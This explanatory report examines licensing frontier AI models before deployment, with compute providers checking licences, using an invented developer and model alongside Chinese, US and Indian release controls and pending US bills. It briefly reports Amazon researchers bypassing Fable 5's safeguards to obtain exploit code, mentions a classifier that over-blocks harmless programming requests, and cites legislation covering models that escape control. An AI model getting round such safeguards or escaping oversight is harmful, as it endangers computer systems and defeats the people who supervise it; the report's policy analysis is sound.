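# Licensing AI models before deployment, with compute providers checking the licence

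## What a deployment licence is and who would check it

A deployment licence is a public authority's permission to put a particular AI model into use, on stated conditions, where the law forbids its use without one. The idea comes from approval regulation, under which, for example, a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. In the arrangement described here, the companies that supply computing power for AI would help enforce the rule by checking for a valid licence before running a model and refusing to run it without one.

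No government appears to run the whole arrangement. Some parts exist, others are proposals, and a few depend on unfinished technology.

### The model and the ways of deploying it

The rules would apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions must be taken before anyone knows whether the model has such capabilities.

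Northlake, an invented developer, has built a model called N-1 with 500 billion weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts and that together make up the model. At two bytes each, they fill a file of about one terabyte, and anyone with that file and suitable machines can run N-1. Northlake trained N-1 on 40 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this took. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the training compute, though answers for millions of users add up. An evaluation is a test of what the model can do, or of how reliably it does what its developer and users intend.

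Northlake can deploy N-1 in three ways. It can use the model only inside the company, to write software or do research. It can offer access over the internet, through a chatbot or an API, which lets other companies' programs send prompts and receive output. Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* describes how its customers used OpenAI's GPT-4 this way while the model stayed on Microsoft's machines. Or Northlake can release the weights for anyone to download.

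The difference between the last two is large for a licensing authority, because Northlake can switch off access over the internet the day a licence lapses but cannot retrieve a file that other people have copied. Even a restricted release can turn into an open one. Anderljung and colleagues recount that when Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for them in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week.

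### Registration, notification, certificate, licence

People often use "licensing" to mean any of four things. Registration means putting Northlake or N-1 on an official list. Notification means telling the authority about an event, such as Northlake starting a large training run or planning a release. An evaluation certificate is a signed statement that N-1 went through particular tests with particular results. It is evidence, whether the results are good or bad, and doesn't give anyone permission to do anything. A deployment licence gives permission to deploy N-1, and the authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

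If the authority never replies, Northlake can still put N-1 on the market under a registration or notification rule, but not under a licensing rule. A duty to notify, combined with a waiting period and a power to object, comes fairly close to a licence.

Lawmakers blur these distinctions too. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a proposal that the AI-law archive AGORA reproduces as the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Its first heading calls for a licensing regime. The text below it would require companies to register with an oversight body, and would make the licence depend on whether they maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. That reads more like a licence for a company than for a model. Both are possible, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, but the difference matters because a company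 can keep excellent procedures and still produce a model that should not be released. The confusion continues in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which calls the voluntary release reviews that the US government set up in 2026 a "de facto" licensing system, although the executive order behind them disclaims any mandatory licence.

### From application to running model

Northlake first applies to the licensing authority, stating which model it wants to deploy, in which of the three forms, for whom and with what safeguards. An evaluator then tests N-1. The evaluator could be Northlake itself, a government institute or an independent firm. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts involved, with enough access, time and money to test the model properly, since a developer evaluating its own model has an interest in a good result.

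The evaluator signs a certificate containing the results. The certificate must identify the exact file tested, for example by a model hash, which is a short number computed from the weights file. The hash changes if any part of the file changes. The authority reviews the certificate with the rest of the application and decides whether to grant a licence. It can refuse even if the test results are good. It might, for example, allow N-1 to be offered over the internet for two years but forbid release of the weights. It would then record the decision, the hash and the conditions in a database that compute providers can consult.

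Northlake now asks its compute provider, Harbor Cloud, for the chips to serve N-1 to the public. Harbor Cloud looks the model up and runs it only if it finds a current licence that covers this model and this use. If the authority later suspends or revokes the licence, Harbor Cloud shuts the model down. Harbor Cloud checks the licence much as an airline clerk checks a passport, without repeating the tests or judging whether N-1 is safe.

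The lookup is easy, but it is harder for Harbor Cloud to know that the job on its machines is a model that needs a licence, and that the file is the licensed N-1 rather than an altered version. This account assumes that it knows both. If Northlake rents the same chips for "data processing" and quietly loads N-1 onto them, nobody checks the database.

### Why compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using these companies. Its argument starts with the data centres where developers train and deploy advanced models, which hold tens of thousands of specialised chips called AI accelerators. Few companies can afford to build one, so many developers rent from a small group of very large providers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Hardware on this scale is hard to hide, its use can be measured, and its owner can cut off a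 customer's access. None of this is true of model weights, which Microsoft notes are trivial to move between countries.

An authority that works through compute providers also deals with fewer firms, because one provider serves several developers. Providers can identify the customers likely to need a licence by how much computing they buy, and not check the rest.

Governments already rely on private companies to help enforce rules. Airlines must keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding in specified cases. Banks must establish who customers are before serving them, known as know-your-customer checks, and act against illicit flows of money. Heim and colleagues add that compute providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material. There are far fewer compute providers able to support frontier AI than there are banks.

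This argument is stronger for training than for deployment. Microsoft concedes that running an advanced model does not take the same highly specialised infrastructure as building one. Anderljung and colleagues warn that because inference is so much cheaper than training, many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to create one. A single copy of N-1 would fit on a server or two, though serving a large public takes thousands of chips. A check at the data centre would therefore affect mass deployment much more than it would affect a small group with a stolen copy and a modest budget.

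The comparison with banks is also weaker where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and colleagues prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud" partly to include firms that supply computing mainly to their own teams, and they want a rule that stops an AI company from avoiding the check by labelling its usage internal. This would make such a provider responsible for the check, but it would still lack the independence of a bank clerk looking at a stranger's papers, so the authority would need to supervise it more closely.

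Their paper gives providers four roles:

- **Securing.** Harbor Cloud protects N-1's weights from theft, with guards and locks, access controls and network defences. A licensing regime depends on this more than it might seem to, because a thief can run a stolen copy elsewhere without asking anyone.
- **Record keeping.** It keeps an account of who used how much computing power and when. Providers collect much of this already in order to send bills. After an accident, the records can help investigators to trace who was responsible.
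- **Verifying.** It actively checks things: the customer's identity, whether a job is training or inference, whether the customer's statements match the usage. Among the examples that Heim and colleagues list is checking whether a deployed frontier system "has an adequate license or certification".
- **Enforcing.** It limits or cuts off computing power for those who break the rules. Here the list of examples includes refusing to deploy an unlicensed model. Milder measures are available, such as slowing a job down until an approval arrives.

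In the N-1 story, the lookup is verification and the refusal is enforcement. Heim and colleagues rightly insist on keeping the two distinct. The authority might order Harbor Cloud to stop N-1 because of police intelligence, even though Harbor Cloud's own checks had found nothing wrong. A failed check, meanwhile, might call for a report to the authority and a question to Northlake before anyone shuts down a model that thousands of customers rely on.

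They offer all this as a conceptual model and say it is not ready to use. In 2024, they judged that providers could easily cut off a customer's account but could not yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to the transcript (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*), Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether tools like Altman's should need a licence. Altman said yes, and when later asked for specific rules, he proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before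 deployment, and independent audits. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines.

Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cope with so vast a technology. Altman replied that he had future, far more powerful systems in mind, and that the models of 2023 did not require a licensing agency.

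Nobody at the hearing clearly distinguished permission to build a model from permission to release it. According to The Washington Times (2023), Altman suggested in his opening statement licensing and testing for "development and release" together.

Nine days later Microsoft endorsed Altman's call and proposed licensing data centres as well. Under its plan a regulator would license powerful models for permitted uses, and developers could deploy them only in licensed data centres. Data centre operators that followed know-your-customer procedures could help assure regulators that developers had the right licences. The N-1 example uses much the same arrangement. Microsoft was not neutral, since it ran OpenAI's models on its own cloud and would have been well placed to qualify for a data centre licence, though its plan also let developers build and license their own data centres.

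Anderljung and colleagues introduced the distinction between the two kinds of licence later that year. They set out three ways to get developers to follow safety standards. Companies can certify themselves voluntarily, a supervisory authority can punish violations, or the state can require a licence beforehand. A deployment licence would work much like drug approval, and developers would keep it only as long as they showed that they met the standards.

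They doubted that this would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can take a model before its release. Developers use models internally, and pay testers to try them, before any launch. Some models may never go on sale, because their owners would rather sell what the models produce. In the N-1 example, Northlake could run the model in its own laboratories for a year before it needed a deployment licence. A development licence would apply earlier, and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before a training run begins. Development licences also have precedents, though fewer. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspections.

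The same paper suggests licensing only the highest-risk activities. It says that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could have been excessive, and warns that regulation can entrench the leading companies. Several of its contributors worked at such companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Political attention then shifted for a while. When Altman returned to Congress in May 2025, the discussion was about how to win the AI race against China, and the senators were largely friendly (Fortune, 2025). By late 2026 permission was back on the agenda in a stricter form. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with the power to decide which laboratories may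 work on "advanced" AI. Under this kind of development licence, Northlake would have needed the department's permission before it trained N-1.

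## Release controls already used in China, the United States and India

China, the United States and India have all tried to control the release of AI models. Since 2023, companies in China have had to clear public AI services with the internet regulator before launch. Although it had no licensing law for AI, the US government interrupted one company's release and delayed another's in the summer of 2026. India asked companies to get permission in March 2024 and dropped the request two weeks later. No compute provider in the three countries appears to check a model's licence before running it, but Chinese hosting companies have made a similar check for websites for about twenty years.

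### China's filing system for AI services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in effect since 15 August 2023, cover services open to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot. The measures do not cover internal deployment, so a Chinese company like Northlake could use N-1 in its own offices without filing.

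China's filing requirement works much more like a licence than a notification, because companies wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they open a service to everyone. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but limited access to invited users. It opened the service to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies had cleared the process.

The developer tests the service itself or pays a firm to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. Officials test the model with their own questions before the CAC accepts the filing. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

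China's current technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced a 2024 document on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that goes against "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer also needs three banks of questions to test the finished model.

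| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum drawn for a test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The cap on refusals stops a developer from passing with a model that declines every awkward question, but the pass marks give little assurance against catastrophic misuse. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and none of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer. The test mainly covers content, especially political content. The CAC has run it at some scale, and its count of filed services rose from 346 in March 2025 to more than 700 by the end of that year.

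Enforcement falls partly on companies between the model developer and the user, such as app operators and app stores. Since 2024 the CAC has told operators of AI apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use. Chinese app stores commonly ask for the filing papers before they list such an app. Apple removed many ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store in the summer of 2023, shortly before the measures took effect. The CAC also runs clean-up campaigns. One that began in April 2025 included unfiled services among its targets, and in its first few months the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products.

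The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that reviews took months. An employee of one AI company said it failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and had to ask its peers what to change. The measures govern only services, so a developer such as DeepSeek can publish a model's weights, and people abroad can download and run them without dealing with the filing system.

### The website filing that hosting companies must check

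The closest working precedent for Harbor Cloud's check is China's website registration system. State Council rules from 2000 and ministry rules from 2005 require a filing or a licence for any website run from a server in mainland China, and they bar hosting companies from connecting a site that lacks a filing number.

The site's owner applies through the host, a company such as Alibaba Cloud, which checks the applicant's identity and the ownership of the domain name. The host then passes the application to the provincial communications authority, which has 20 working days to deal with it. The owner must show the resulting number at the foot of the home page, and anyone can look it up in a database run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. If the owner points an unfiled domain name at one of the host's servers, the host blocks the site. An owner who moves to another host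 must add the new host to the filing. In 2023 the ministry extended the system to mobile apps and barred app stores from distributing unfiled ones.

This is close to the arrangement imagined for N-1, but website hosts have an easier job than compute providers would. A browser sends the domain name with almost every request, so the host can identify the site without examining its content. A computing job on rented chips carries no such label. The website authority also only records who is responsible for a site. It doesn't test anything, and the owner can rewrite every page the next day without invalidating the filing. A licence for N-1 would mean little if Northlake could change the model's weights that freely.

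Owners who don't want to file can put their site on a server in Hong Kong or abroad, which usually makes it slower for mainland visitors. The delay would matter less for a chatbot than for most websites, because a fraction of a second is small compared with the time a large model takes to answer. China can still block foreign sites at its borders, which most other countries could not do or would not want to do.

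### Testing by agreement, and Executive Order 14409

The US government began testing AI models before release through voluntary agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models that developers offer for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered theirs since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, and many of the other leading laboratories joined later. Under these agreements, CAISI can report a problem to the developer but cannot stop the release.

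In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The White House began work on an executive order, and officials argued for weeks about how strict the testing should be and how far it should be compulsory. President Trump withdrew an earlier version over fears for American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to build two things.

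One was a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The benchmarks cover hacking but not biological weapons or any other danger.

The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model is released to other trusted partners. People often describe this as 30 days before public release, but a general launch could come later still. The order sets no public pass mark and no penalty for a bad result.

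Under a clause that the White House has cited ever since, nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing because it limits only what officials can do under that section. A general provision further down preserves any authority that an agency already has by law, and the Commerce Department used such authority ten days later.

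The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that, because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and the public gets no chance to comment on them. The firm also warned that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry takes part.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners working on cyber defence could use it.

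On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

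The concern came from Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models on its cloud. Its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had then tried the same demonstration on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. If that is right, the order did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used a different model. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its evidence.

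In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said assessing the risks was CAISI's job, not his bureau's. Applications for export licences normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said this type of letter did not need their approval and that no interagency review had taken place.

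This kind of letter is called an "is-informed" letter because it informs one company that it needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip firms about particular customers in China, and does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two other new features. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had suggested otherwise. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

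The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

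In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests in everyday programming more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old ones were already that good, it is hard to see what standard the company had failed to meet on 12 June. DW reported that Reuters had seen a letter in which Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to promises by Anthropic, including one to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most advanced models and computing power for its tests.

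Anthropic enforced the whole order itself. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, which took the models down on its own service and later had to restore them on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies had no register to check. Amazon's role was closer to giving information to the authorities than to controlling access to the models.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reported the request in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) and described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Axios's source said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

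OpenAI complied on 26 June. It said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from everyone, including the people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber danger.

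CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. In the second week of July a source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement that Axios printed in *Scoop* (2026), and the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. Yet OpenAI too said that it had received a green light from the government, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

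The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify any. He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The process was fairly quick, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair or understandable, because nobody has published the tests, the results, the changes or the reasons for the decision. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

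### The unpublished framework and GPT-6 Astra

The executive order was supposed to replace this improvisation with a regular procedure. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was ready but would not describe it. Staff from leading technology companies went to the White House the next day to go over it.

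*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it would focus on American developers' top models and exempt open-weight models. There is a practical case for the exemption, since open-weight models were still less capable than the best closed ones. It would be odd as a permanent rule, because nobody can recall released weights, so a check before release matters most for open-weight models.

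In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that smaller companies and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview in August. They might have to meet standards that their largest competitors had already read. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner listed open questions, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

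GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, should have been the first big test of the new procedure. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level that GPT-5.6 had stayed below, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI again began with a limited group. The purpose, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), was to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities first. This time general access was due within days.

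OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests, but it presented that as its own decision, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Neither that report nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model mentions a government review. One may still have taken place under the new framework, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a review or never had one.

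### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner made the fullest case that the administration has created a licensing system in an earlier article, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps amount to a licensing regime when taken together, though no single step does. The administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when the public may have the model. He also argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could regard a request from the White House as optional. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to one president holding this power in secret, without a statute authorising it.

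The administration says that testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies choose their own release dates. Axios' source gave some support for this, saying that OpenAI had been working with the government on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. Fear of the same treatment therefore cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. But Kessler's testimony counts against the administration's claim. When a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

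From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic could not lawfully let foreigners use Fable or Mythos unless the government granted it a licence. This was literally a licensing requirement, though it applied to one company and came after the launch. OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without a reply from the government, but it would have run a serious risk of receiving its own letter. Conner's description therefore fits June and July well, but it is harder to apply to the months since August because there is so little public evidence.

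A compute provider could not have used any of this, because the government published no list of covered models, no record of its decisions and no identifier for the version it had examined. If Northlake had brought N-1 to Harbor Cloud that summer, Harbor Cloud would have had to ask Northlake whether the White House objected.

### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to users in India. It also told them to label such models as fallible and to report within 15 days on what they had done. The advisory came shortly after Google's Gemini chatbot angered the government with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

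The ministry did not define "under-testing" or specify any tests, application procedure or deadline for its reply. Since every large language model makes mistakes, "unreliable" could have covered all of them. Start-ups protested at once. Within days the minister of state responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the request was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups, but the advisory contained no such exemption.

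On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement advisory, which kept the labelling requirement but dropped the requirement to get permission. There is no sign that any company had applied for permission by then, or that the ministry had assigned anyone to evaluate models. The original advisory was based on India's information technology rules of 2021, which require platforms to exercise due diligence over unlawful content but contain no procedure for approving AI models.

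## The legal power to require a licence

A permission rule that is to last longer than India's needs a law behind it, and legislators have drafted such laws at four strengths.

The mildest kind of law requires developers to publish safety information. It costs little, delays no releases, and lets outsiders hold a company to its published commitments, but a developer could still publish a worrying test result and release the model the same afternoon. A testing duty requires developers to submit their models to tests that cannot stop a release. Officials learn what the models can do without having to defend a decision on each one, which is attractive while the science of testing is young. A blocking power lets the government stop a model if it shows that the model is dangerous, so most models are released without intervention and the government has to justify each block. A licensing law forbids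 release until an authority has approved the model. The case for it is strongest where a mistake cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

A blocking power and a licence differ most when the authority is slow or unsure, because N-1's deployment goes ahead under a blocking power but waits under a licence. Under a blocking power, Harbor Cloud would have to refuse only the models on a forbidden list, whereas under a licence it would have to refuse every covered model missing from a permitted list. If Northlake altered a few of N-1's weights, the new file's hash would match neither list, so a provider relying on hashes alone would run the file under a blocking power and refuse it under a licence.

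### What S. 5616 required of developers and providers

Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in the U.S. Senate on 19 December 2024. The bill expired two weeks later when that Congress ended. It is still worth reading closely because it combined a review of models before release with duties for cloud companies.

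The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so N-1, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would have narrowly qualified. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation, limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, that compared what people could do with the model against what they could do without it. According to the full text in AGORA's archive, Northlake would have had to run this evaluation itself, then send the office the results and written notice that it wanted to deploy.

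The office could then open a review. It had 90 days to finish and five more to tell Northlake the outcome. If it found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, it could prohibit deployment, giving its reasons. Northlake could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other breaches could cost $1 million a day.

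S. 5616 stopped short of licensing. It created a power to block deployment, with a testing duty attached. The bill forbade people to deploy a model that the office had prohibited, but not one that the office was still reviewing, and the office did not have to review anything. Northlake could apparently have sent its notice on Monday and released N-1 on Tuesday, unless the Secretary had used a separate power to set timelines by regulation. The bill also defined deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, which left internal deployment out of the review.

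Compute providers had much lighter duties. Companies had to report the location and ownership of any data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could train N-1 in two weeks if they ran perfectly. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips had to follow know-your-customer standards only for foreign customers. They would have recorded each customer's name, internet address, beneficial owners and place of use, and reported customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

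Harbor Cloud would not have had to make any of these checks on Northlake if Northlake were American. The bill also did not require Harbor Cloud to ask which model a customer was running, find out whether the office had prohibited it, or refuse to run it. Serving a prohibited N-1 would not have counted as deploying it, because the bill defined deployment as something the developer does. A provider that knew about the prohibition might have been liable under ordinary criminal law for aiding an offence, but one that never looked would probably not have been.

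### Testing duties without a veto

Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handing over code, training data and weights on request. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would attack the model as skilled criminals might and write a report on the results, but it would have no power to fail the model, so Northlake could deploy N-1 even after a terrible report.

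The bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended "licensing requirements" and proposals for automated monitoring of hardware use and cloud deployments. There is a good argument for this order, because Congress would see how informative the tests were before making any decision depend on their results. However, for at least a year nobody could stop a release under the bill.

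According to PolicyRisk's summary (2026), Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release. A company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The bill's text (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model by its dangerous capabilities, including those that someone could add by modifying it, rather than by training compute. Three weeks is enough time for officials to warn the people who run vulnerable systems, but giving the NSA the weights also creates another copy that could be stolen.

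### Powers to stop a dangerous model

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, applies the word "license" to evaluators, not models. Under the July text, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, which are private firms that have shown their independence from the AI industry. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The firm would get unredacted records and access to staff. At least every six months, it would report on whether the developer's precautions were adequate for both internal use and public releases. Somewhat smaller developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.

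None of this gives N-1 permission to run or takes it away. The power to stop a model is in the bill's emergency section, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Anthropic's draft legislation and California's law on frontier models use thresholds of the same size. The word "imminent" narrows the power at least as much as the thresholds do, because it would be hard to apply to a model that might help a terrorist some time next year.

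The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, without a warning if the danger is too close to allow one. Northlake would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Under a licence requirement, by contrast, N-1 would stay off the market until Northlake had made its case.

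An order binds Northlake, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows about the order and helps them do what it forbids, which could include Harbor Cloud. A provider that kept serving N-1 after hearing of the order would risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and its managers would risk prison if they did so wilfully. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers fine-tuned and compressed versions of N-1, and later models trained largely on its outputs. This goes well beyond S. 5616. Still, Harbor Cloud would not have to check anything in advance, and would have to act only after being told of an order.

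The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they did in June 2026, though they might try to justify the same restriction on other grounds.

A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Any authority that revokes licences needs developers to have this ability. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

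Since at least September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a power to block AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty on developers to design against catastrophic risks, a federal power to block certain unsafe models, and a right to challenge a block in court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. That would put part of the burden of proof on Northlake without making it wait for approval. The negotiators had published no text when the talks stalled at the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until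 after the election.

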